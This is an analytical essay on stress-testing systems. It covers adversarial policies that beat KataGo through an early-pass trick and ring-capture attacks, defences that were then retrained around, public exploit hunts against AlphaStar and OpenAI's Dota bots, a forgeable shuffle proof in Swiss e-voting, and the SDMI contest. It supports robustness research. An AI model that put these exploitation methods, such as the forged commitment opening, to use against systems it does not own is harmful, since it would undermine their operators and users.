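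A random network loses every game to a strong opponent and learns very little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later one each time the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the final network, they raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has sample games by an adversary trained for 545 million steps, which is practice on a scale no human challenger has had before a match.

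The first adversary won by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer scoring rules then gave the adversary the win. *Approximate exploitability*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, describes a similar weakness in a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, that they trained themselves. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded those games to the AlphaZero copy.

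Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then repeated the training, and the new adversary found a more serious flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture.

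This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the flaw. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, so no single ranking can predict all these results.

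Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. Finding it took both an open program and a deliberate search for weaknesses.

### From an open program to closed ones

The flaw was much easier to use than to find. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

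Other players then used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, which the Chinese company Tencent has kept closed. The adversary itself was less effective against new opponents. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs. People had understood the general idea of the ring and could adjust it to a new opponent. Keeping FineArt closed may have made its flaws harder to discover, but it did not protect the program from a flaw that researchers had found elsewhere.

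### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary later won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits a move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Anyone who had tested the repair only with the known attack would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was gone.

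*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each time training new attackers against a frozen version of the defended program. The first was Wu's method, as used in later KataGo networks. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and with figures from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work.

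| Frozen target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
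| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the defences cannot be ranked by win rate. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use some form of ring. Wu confirmed in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that even the newly trained attack and the one on the vision transformer do so. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one variation gave it little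 protection from the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The difficulty is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power in the nine-round experiment as teaching the program to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a method called MADRID that might reduce this computation. It looks for situations that a program handles badly, and it doesn't need to train an adversary first.

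### Professionals against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

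Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by four and a half points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won the third by eleven and a half points, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). In the second game, he played conventional Go to protect his head start, choosing an opening that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

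Shin could practise against KataGo as much as he liked, and he still needed two stones and a large advantage in time. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones. The versions differ, and Wu has since trained KataGo against ring attacks, so the two handicaps give only a rough idea of how much one program's average-case and worst-case performance can differ.

### Did AlphaGo have the same flaw?

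DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company could train an adversary against it. Indirect evidence about whether it was vulnerable to ring attacks is mixed. These attacks have beaten many strong programs, including one built on a vision transformer, so one type of neural network can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, or learning from games against oneself. The AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie had learned entirely from games that earlier versions played against themselves, so it could plausibly have had the same flaw.

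The case is weaker for the version that beat Lee, because its networks had learned from hundreds of thousands of games between skilled human players. Weaknesses can also differ between versions of one program. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on KataGo's 2022 network did not work well against a much earlier KataGo network.

AlphaGo's match record hardly helps to decide the question. What matters is how likely that record would be if AlphaGo had the flaw, compared with how likely it would be if it did not:

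P(record | flaw) / P(record | no flaw)

KataGo's first three years suggest that professionals who are trying to play well are very unlikely to stumble on the ring attack. AlphaGo would therefore have won about as often whether or not it was vulnerable to the attack, so its match record should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it was. Lee's win in the fourth game shows that AlphaGo could misjudge a position, but not that it had this weakness.

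Ke Jie is more confident. In August 2026 he said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing confusing, foolish-looking moves, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this in 2017. This account comes from *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-posted item on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He may be right, but only DeepMind could check, and only if it still has a working copy of the 2017 program to train an adversary against.

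## StarCraft and Dota: short matches, anonymous play and public access

After AlphaGo, DeepMind turned to the video game StarCraft II, while the San Francisco AI company OpenAI worked on Dota 2. Both games run in real time and hide much of the map from each side. They also have large online communities, so the two companies could test their programs in more ways than a chess or Go match allows. Between 2017 and 2019, the programs played professionals in private and on stage, ordinary players anonymously, and anyone who wanted to look for their weaknesses. Opponents could learn much more about a program in some of these tests than in others.

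### AlphaStar's private wins

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and professionals usually specialise in one. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, learned first by imitating human games, then by playing in a "league" of hundreds of versions of itself.

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by five games to none. A week later it beat his teammate Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. TLO was a Zerg specialist playing as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had been trained for, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

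Neither man met the same opponent twice. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the results, the company drew its agents from a weighted mixture of league members and used each only once. It chose the weights so that no member of the league could beat the mixture on average. If pᵢ is the weight on agent i, u(i, j) is that agent's average score against agent j, and v is the score of an even match, then:

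Σ pᵢ · u(i, j) ≥ v, for every agent j in the league

Like choosing rock, paper or scissors at random, this is a sensible defence against an opponent who looks for habits. But the guarantee covers only strategies that some agent in the league already plays, and a human may use a new one.

Changing agents between games also limited what the professionals could learn. Noticing a bad habit in one game helped MaNa in the next only if the next agent shared it. The ten wins were therefore close to ten first encounters, and they are good evidence of strength in first encounters. A program that won 74% of such games would win ten in a row only about 5% of the time.

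DeepMind published replays of every game, and outsiders used them to question how AlphaStar had won. The company had reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Korzekwa pointed out that people reach their highest speeds outside combat, often by pressing one key repeatedly. In fights, professionals' peak rates over five seconds were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute. AlphaStar's peaks were close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, with no misplaced clicks. Korzekwa thought that speed had probably decided the games, although he found this harder to prove than many critics assumed. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

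### Why MaNa won in January

During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game live and won. His opponent was a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the December agents could see all visible units at once. MaNa harassed the prototype with raids, and it handled its units badly in response.

Korzekwa thought the new camera and a shorter training run were the main reasons for the loss. The prototype seemed to have trouble with events on opposite sides of the map. An agent with a camera can't see all of these at once, so it has to remember them. The prototype had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. The agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the prototype, lost 94% of their games against the ones that played MaNa.

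DeepMind's internal ratings count against both explanations. The camera version reached a rating above 7,000, almost level with a new agent that had trained for the same time without a camera. The camera version trained against a league that was already strong, so it probably gained more from its seven days than the league's agents had from their first seven. Its handicaps therefore seem to have weakened it only slightly against other agents. But a rating based on games between agents would miss any weakness that no agent in the league could exploit.

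MaNa may have found such a weakness. Korzekwa took this explanation seriously but ranked it below the other two because nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the December agents would have mishandled the same raids. It deserves a little more weight than he gave it, since MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar, and players reported similar blunders from versions that DeepMind released months later. The explanations also overlap, because a short training run can leave a flaw uncorrected. MaNa's win could also have been chance, since a program that beats him four times out of five still loses the other game. DeepMind could have learned more by letting MaNa try the same raids on the December agents and on a fully trained camera version.

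### Anonymous play on the ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the online ranking system that matches players of similar strength. Only people who had opted in could face it, and it played under anonymous accounts. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes three stages of testing for each race. A version that had only imitated humans played 30 games, a version from partway through league training played 60, and the final version played 30 more. The final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

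For the final version, the researchers worked out the rating from the results themselves. In Blizzard's model, a player rated r beats an opponent rated rᵢ with a probability of about:

P(win) = Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a rating difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimate is the value of r that makes the observed wins and losses most likely. The researchers checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent games and got an estimate of 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 that Blizzard reported.

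After thirty games, the standard error of a rating is still at least 130 points under this model, and a player with a 130-point lead has a 59% chance of winning. This uncertainty matters much more for comparing the three races than for the main claim, since the version that had only imitated humans averaged 3,699 and was already above 84% of players.

Anonymity made AlphaStar's rating more trustworthy. Human players earn their ratings in games where both sides play as they usually do, often under anonymous names. If people had known they were facing AlphaStar, they might have tried strange tactics or stopped caring about the result, and its rating would have meant something different from theirs. Vinyals and colleagues chose blind conditions for this reason, but acknowledged that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play."

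Anonymity was also hard to keep. The researchers halted the midpoint evaluation because the system lost its anonymity after 50 games, when its rating was still rising. In the final test they spread the games over several accounts, partly to keep the system from being recognised.

Korzekwa describes how players spotted AlphaStar. The Dutch streamer Lowko beat an opponent that had behaved oddly, then saw in the replay that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts strong players use to select sets of units. Others posted replays of suspected AlphaStar games, in which the opponent sometimes walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept repeating a failing plan.

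For the rating, DeepMind was right to halt the midpoint test, because results against a mix of ordinary and forewarned opponents would not have cleanly measured performance against either group. But it also gave up the chance to leave the same version online under its own name and record how far its rating fell as people studied it.

The company had done some of this work inside the league. Agents called main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and the exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. It is evidence of that, but the main agents kept changing and the exploiters were periodically reset to their starting point, whereas the researchers who attacked KataGo trained their adversary against a fixed copy.

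As with the KataGo adversary, no single ranking could predict all the results within the league. The researchers counted about three million cycles in which agent A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. Nearly all involved an exploiter, and only about 200 were among main agents alone. DeepMind's later post about the ladder test, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), quotes MaNa, who praised the final version but added that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses."

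### OpenAI's one-on-one bot

Dota 2 is normally a game between two teams of five, with each player controlling one hero. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other. Some tournaments also include one-on-one games, and OpenAI built its first bot for these.

The bot played leading professionals during the week of the game's world championship, The International, in August 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the results:

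| Date | Opponent | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-on-one player | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 2–0 |

The bot won 26 games and lost one, but the 27 games did not test a single program, because OpenAI changed the bot during the week. Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. OpenAI then added that purchase to the bot's training. On Wednesday the newest version was playing very well except at the start of the game, so the engineers combined the two versions, using Monday's for the opening and the newest for the rest. They finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. Deep Blue's team also changed it between games, and in both cases a weakness that showed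 up once might be gone the next time. Such changes are an ordinary part of development, and OpenAI described them openly.

One result from that week involves an older version. After losing six games, Sumail called the bot unbeatable. He then played the version from the day before and won two games out of three. He may have learned something from his defeats, or the older bot may simply have been weaker. Chance is a third possibility. If his two wins had been equally likely to fall anywhere in the nine games, both would have come in the last three with a probability of:

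3 / 36 ≈ 0.08

A day's training did not usually change the bot enormously. OpenAI found that the 11 August version won 60% of its games against the 10 August version. Sumail's own learning may therefore have played some part in his results, but nine games are too few to tell.

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International for anyone to play. People played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means possible, and found three kinds of exploit. In the first, a player kept luring the creeps away just as they appeared, until dozens were chasing him around the map and the bot's tower slowly fell. In the second, a player bought two items that made his hero faster than the bot's, used the extra speed to get an early kill, and then had to use that lead to get another kill. In the third, a player hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the very start of the game.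 This took a lot of skill, but several players rated below most of the professionals managed it.

Irpan, a blogger who followed the project, notes that the public played an older version than the one that had beaten the professionals. Some of the exploits might have failed against the latest bot. OpenAI expected it could fix them by adding the situations to training, as with the magic-wand problem. Still, the professionals had played at most ten games each, mostly in a normal style, so their results gave little indication that the bot could lose to a trail of creeps.

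### OpenAI Five on stage and in private

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team. It played with a restricted set of heroes, 17 of 117 in its final version. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the program's main public and private matches against strong human players.

On 5 August 2018 the bot won two public games against a team of commentators, then lost a third in which the audience had picked its heroes. Four days later it played the professional team Team Secret in private. Team Secret surrendered the first game after 17 minutes but won the next two. These results would fit a team that was learning fast, though three games are far too few to be sure. Later that month the bot lost both of its games on stage at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that a third party had chosen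 the heroes and that the bot had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

OpenAI then kept training the same program for months, and on 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) wrote that both its bot and AlphaStar had earlier beaten good professionals in private but lost their live matches. These results are weak evidence that playing on stage is a harder test, because different versions played in private and live. OpenAI Five lost its live matches in August 2018 and won its private ones, against Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance, between October and February, after much more training. The version of AlphaStar that lost live was the camera prototype.

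Irpan lists the three private series that OpenAI announced after the OG match, all won by its program. The private loss to Team Secret is not among them, but it appears in the table that Berner and colleagues published in December. The version that lost was much weaker than the one OG faced, so the omission matters less than it might. Still, anyone who heard only about the wins would have had an incomplete record of the program's private results against professionals.

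The match against OG lasted only two games, and a bot with an even chance in each game would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. OG's Johan Sundstein, known as N0tail, said afterwards that his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and that after 50 games his team would be winning "very very reliably". He thought the bot had flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see. He had just lost, so he may have been too hopeful, but OpenAI's researchers also saw limits to what the match showed. Berner and colleagues wrote that one such win indicates great skill but does not prove that a program can cope with everything the human community might try.

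### Four days of open play

OpenAI opened the bot to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena, to find out whether people could exploit it. The bot did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same version and could reuse any tactic that worked.

The bot played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 and lost 42, a winning rate of 99.4%. Of the wins, 3,140 were games that the human players had abandoned, in some cases as soon as both sides had picked their heroes. Without these, the record is:

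4,075 / (4,075 + 42) = 99.0%

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports 4,075 wins, but its 99.4% win rate comes from a larger total that includes abandoned games. Counting those games as wins is defensible, because people mostly quit when they were losing and the bot never quit. But a game that ends before anyone has moved is almost no evidence of how well the bot resists a determined opponent.

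One team won ten games in a row. If every game had been an independent draw with a 0.6% chance of a human win, the probability of any particular ten games all going that way would have been:

0.006¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²³

Even with more than 7,000 places for such a run to begin, the chance would be less than one in a million billion. This calculation is too easy on the alternative, though, since the 0.6% is an average over thousands of teams and many were weak. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games. At that rate, ten straight wins would still happen only once in about 1.6 million attempts:

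0.24¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

The winning teams played only about 175 games in total (42 wins at a 24% win rate), so luck remains a very poor explanation for ten wins in a row. A team would need to win about 74% of its games to have even a 5% chance of such a streak in ten games.

The way this team played suggests that it had a special method and was not just extremely good at Dota, which the numbers alone can't show. ONE Esports reports that it used the same plan throughout. Its players spread out to attack along different paths and avoided large team fights, in which the bot was strong. They killed creeps before these could reach their base, which kept their buildings' protection active. They also turned invisible to escape, which the bot had not learned to handle, and bought items that damage buildings quickly. The bot was slow to defend the structure it had to protect once that structure was exposed.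 The world champions had lost both their games five days before the Arena opened, so a team that won ten straight had very probably learned something about this particular opponent.

Reports differ on how many other teams won repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) counts three more teams with three wins in a row, but Berner and colleagues say that 29 teams shared the 42 wins. If one team won ten games and the other 28 won at least one each, at most two of those 28 could have won three. On either count, very few teams beat the bot more than once.

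Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that the community had catalogued the bot's weaknesses without finding the easy exploits found in hand-programmed bots. This is a fair reading of the Arena's four days, since players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord and the successful plan still needed a coordinated team. Brockman also said that the bot's scripted parts, such as its rules for buying items, were a clear weakness that further training would not remove.

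The Arena tested the bot's resistance to study less than the number of games suggests. Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, so most met the bot only a few times. Unlike the KataGo researchers, they could not set up a position and try different moves, and an ordinary game of Dota lasts about 45 minutes. The first human victory came after six hours, in game 459. If the chance of a human win had been constant, the probability of waiting that long would have been about 7%, which is weak evidence that people improved as they shared what they had seen. OpenAI retired the bot from competition when the event ended, and nobody found out how many more teams could have learned the ten-win method.

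### What each format measured

| Test | What opponents could study | Result | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Almost nothing, with a new agent each game | 10–0 | First-encounter strength |
| AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | Little, while anonymity lasted | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Average strength |
| One-on-one bot against professionals, 2017 | A few games each, with changes during the week | 26–1 | First-encounter strength |
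| One-on-one bot in open play, 2017 | More than 1,000 games, by any method | Three kinds of exploit | Resistance to study |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | Two games in the match | 2–0 | First-encounter strength |
| OpenAI Five in the Arena, 2019 | A frozen version for four days | 7,215–42, with ten losses to one team | Average strength, and resistance to brief study |

The Arena is the only one of these tests that measured the bot's average performance and also gave some idea of its worst case, because a large crowd played against a version that stayed the same. The bot won 99.4% of its games against the public as a whole. The worst results came from a few persistent teams, including one that worked out how to beat the bot and won ten games in a row.

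OpenAI later measured the bot against a much stronger opponent. It trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computing power that had gone into OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players would average 0.5 each, and OpenAI Five scored less than 0.02 against Rerun. Its exploitability was therefore at least:

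0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48

The largest possible value is 0.5. Rerun learned by playing against itself rather than by searching for OpenAI Five's weaknesses, so a true best response would do at least as well against OpenAI Five. No team in the Arena could play like Rerun, and OpenAI Five's 99.4% record there did not show how far it was from perfect play.

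## The Swiss e-voting test of 2019

In February 2019, Swiss Post, the national postal service, invited anyone in the world to attack its new online voting system. It hoped to supply the system to the cantons, the regions that run Swiss elections. Nobody broke in during the four-week test. In the same weeks, researchers who had not joined the test read the system's source code and found that whoever ran one step of the count could change votes and still produce a proof that the votes were intact.

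### The rules and the official result

Some cantons had offered online voting since 2004. To offer it to all their voters, they needed a system with "complete verifiability", which lets voters check that the system recorded their vote correctly and lets auditors check that nobody altered votes afterwards. Federal rules also required certification and publication of the source code. In 2017 the federal government and the cantons added a public intrusion test, in which outsiders who follow the test's rules may attack a system without risk of prosecution.

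The test ran from 25 February to 24 March. According to the Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), the test system matched the one planned for real votes, except that Swiss Post had switched off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses. A security company, SCRT, ran the test and judged the reports that participants submitted. Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 francs for each useful report, up to a total of 150,000 francs. The largest sums were for ways to manipulate votes without detection, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

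The rules barred participants from attacking the cantons, the companies that print voting papers or Swiss Post's other services, and from flooding the servers with traffic. They also excluded attacks on voters' own computers and attempts to trick people with fake messages. Critics objected that real attackers would ignore all of these limits. In the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, officials conceded that some forbidden attacks carried real risks, but argued that there were better ways to control those risks and that such a test could not realistically simulate human error. They also denied that the test was meant to prove the system unhackable.

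3,186 people from 137 countries registered, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, and 822 people collected test voting cards. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. SCRT accepted 16 of them, all for minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid out 2,000 francs. Swiss Post announced in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* that around 3,200 experts had "inflicted targeted attacks" on the system. That is about the number who registered and almost three times the number who logged in.

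Swiss Post had released the source code on 7 February so that participants could prepare. Its *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement* required readers to register individually, keep the code to themselves and report any flaw confidentially. They also had to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the owners before publishing, unless the owners agreed to a different period. Under the 45-day rule, someone who reported a flaw the day the code was released could not have published it until 24 March, the last day of the test, and any further exchange about it would have restarted the wait.

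Delaying publication gives a company time to repair a flaw before criminals can use it. But federal rules gave anyone the right to study the code and publish the results, and critics thought the agreement restricted that right unlawfully. Unofficial copies of the code were soon circulating, and Scytl (2019), the Spanish company that wrote the software, reported finding some by 22 February.

### A proof that insiders could forge

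An online voting system has to count votes without revealing who cast them. In the Swiss system, the voter's device encrypts the vote, and servers called mixers then shuffle the encrypted votes in turn. Each mixer also re-encrypts every vote, so nobody can match the votes that come out with the votes that went in. A dishonest operator could use this step to swap some votes for others. Each mixer therefore has to supply a mathematical proof that its output contains exactly the votes it received, without revealing their new order.

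The proof relies on commitments, which work like numbers in sealed envelopes. The mixer has to fix certain numbers about the shuffle before a random challenge determines what it must show about them. In simplified form, it commits to a number a by choosing a random number r and publishing:

C = Hʳ · Gᵃ

H and G are public numbers, and the multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. The mixer opens the envelope by revealing a and r, and anyone can check that they produce C.

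This works only if nobody knows how G and H are related. Suppose the operator knows a number e for which G = Hᵉ. Then C is the same as H raised to the power r + e·a, and the operator can pretend to have committed to a different number, b, by revealing a new random number:

r′ = r + e·(a − b)

If e is 3, for example, a commitment to 5 with r = 2 gives H¹⁷, because 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. A commitment to 4 with r = 5 also gives H¹⁷, so the operator can open the same commitment as either 5 or 4.

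This is normally safe, because computing e from G and H would take far too long even on the fastest computers. But Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, showed that the Swiss code created each of these public numbers by raising a known number to a random secret exponent. The mixer, the machine whose honesty the proof was supposed to establish, created the numbers and therefore held, at least briefly, the exponents that reveal e.

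Lewis and her colleagues forged a proof for a small example in which the winner changed, and it passed the system's own check. As a simple repair, they suggested deriving G and H from a public scrambling formula, so that nobody knows the exponents, and having every auditor check that step too.

The researchers published their findings on 12 March, 33 days after the code's release. They had not signed Swiss Post's agreement and used an unofficial copy of the code, which other researchers with official access confirmed was genuine. They arranged the timing of publication with Swiss Post and the Chancellery. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern found the same flaw independently.

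Haines then joined the other three to write *How not to prove your election outcome*, which describes further flaws. In several of the system's proofs, a calculation that should have covered the whole claim left part of it out, so a cheat could make the proof first and then choose a claim to fit. With one version of this trick, a corrupted program on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote while the voter saw all the right confirmation codes. That flaw also affected an older system that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the national vote of 19 May. The company said nobody had manipulated earlier votes this way, because the nonsense votes would have shown up at the count.

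### Why four weeks of attacks missed it

The participants attacked as outsiders on the internet, with little more than black-box access to the voting servers, but the forgery required control of a mixer. SCRT acknowledged in its report, which PortSwigger quotes, that the scope for attacking votes on the server side was "very limited since the back-end was not directly accessible".

A reader could find the flaw in the few lines of code that generated G and H, but even a complete recording of the mixers' output would not have exposed it. G and H look equally random whether or not someone knows the exponents behind them, and an honest mixer passes the check either way.

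A larger crowd would hardly have helped. If each of n people independently has a chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 822 people with voting cards had a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them would find it would be 99.97%. If each had a 0.01% chance, it would be about 8%. Anyone who only attacked from outside had practically no chance of finding the mixing flaw. Participants who also read the code had a much better chance, but the prizes gave them little reason to do so. The three most serious flaws fell outside the scope of the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the running system.

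Swiss Post published counts for both kinds of work at the end of March:

| | Attacking the running system | Reading the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

The steering committee that wrote the final report called the source-code findings the most valuable and recommended considering rewards for such work in future. It also suspected that publicity about the hacking test had drawn more people to the code, so the test may have indirectly helped expose the flaws.

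The official auditors had the access they needed, but as far as Haines and colleagues knew, none had noticed that the software already contained a safe method for generating the public numbers and did not use it. Scytl had assumed in its formal security proof that the mixing step was sound. It took more readers, with no stake in the certificate, to show that the proof failed.

### Who could have used the flaw

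Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system. It said that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge, and that the new system had never run a real vote. It admitted that people had known of the error since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, which would explain why the safe method was in the code but unused.

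The Federal Chancellery agreed in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the flaw did not let intruders into the system, but it called the flaw significant and said the system did not meet the legal requirements. It told Swiss Post to improve its security processes and reconsider the conditions for reading the code. The Chancellery also promised to review its own certification procedure.

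Swiss Post was right that outsiders could not exploit the flaw. Lewis and colleagues also thought that only a malicious administrator or the supplier of the mixing software could do so, and they saw no sign that anyone had planted the flaw. One of their two attacks required secret random values from voters' devices, and the other worked only with certain ways of encoding the candidates.

But the proof is meant to guard against insiders. The rules required the result to remain checkable as long as at least one server-side component was honest. If the public has to trust the people who run the mixers, the proof adds very little.

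### What an unbroken system proves

Twenty years earlier, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier had explained in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) why surviving such a test proves little. Organisers usually restrict what attackers may know and what counts as a win. Nobody can tell how much competent work went into the attempts, since a hundred people may all have tried the same thing. And the prizes are usually too small to attract experts.

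His best example is FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, but cryptographers broke the cipher repeatedly, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

Schneier also priced the work at $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, which he thought was not enough time even to dig through the code. With a franc worth about a dollar, the top Swiss prize would have paid for ten weeks of one expert's time at the same rate. That is a more serious offer, but only a successful attacker would collect it. The 2,000 francs that Swiss Post paid would have covered 16 hours.

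The Swiss test was fairer than most of the contests Schneier had in mind, because participants could get the code and an outside company judged the reports. His objection that contests don't control how much effort goes into them still applies. Nobody knows how skilled the participants were, and anyone who found a way in could have kept it quiet. Schneier compares a contest to offering $10,000 to whoever can steal a book from his house. A burglar might get in, look around and decide to come back when there is something better to take.

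Schneier wrote about a company that ran a contest to break an encrypted file without explaining its cipher, and said that if nobody won, "it means nothing". The Swiss result is more informative because hundreds of people had a reasonable chance of finding common mistakes in the public-facing part of the system, and they found only minor ones. It is still weak evidence about the parts they could not reach.

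### The music industry's challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, ran a much more restrictive contest in 2000. It invited the public to defeat six technologies for controlling copies of music and offered a $10,000 prize for each. Four were watermarks, faint changes to a recording that carry hidden information.

Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe the terms of the SDMI contest in *Reading Between the Lines*. The contest lasted about three weeks, and a licence forbade any use of the music files afterwards. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, plus a second marked song from which they had to remove it. They could submit attempts to an automatic checker, but they got no documentation and no copy of the software that added or detected the marks, so they had less information than a real pirate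 would have had. For one of the other technologies, SDMI supplied no music at all, so the team could not begin.

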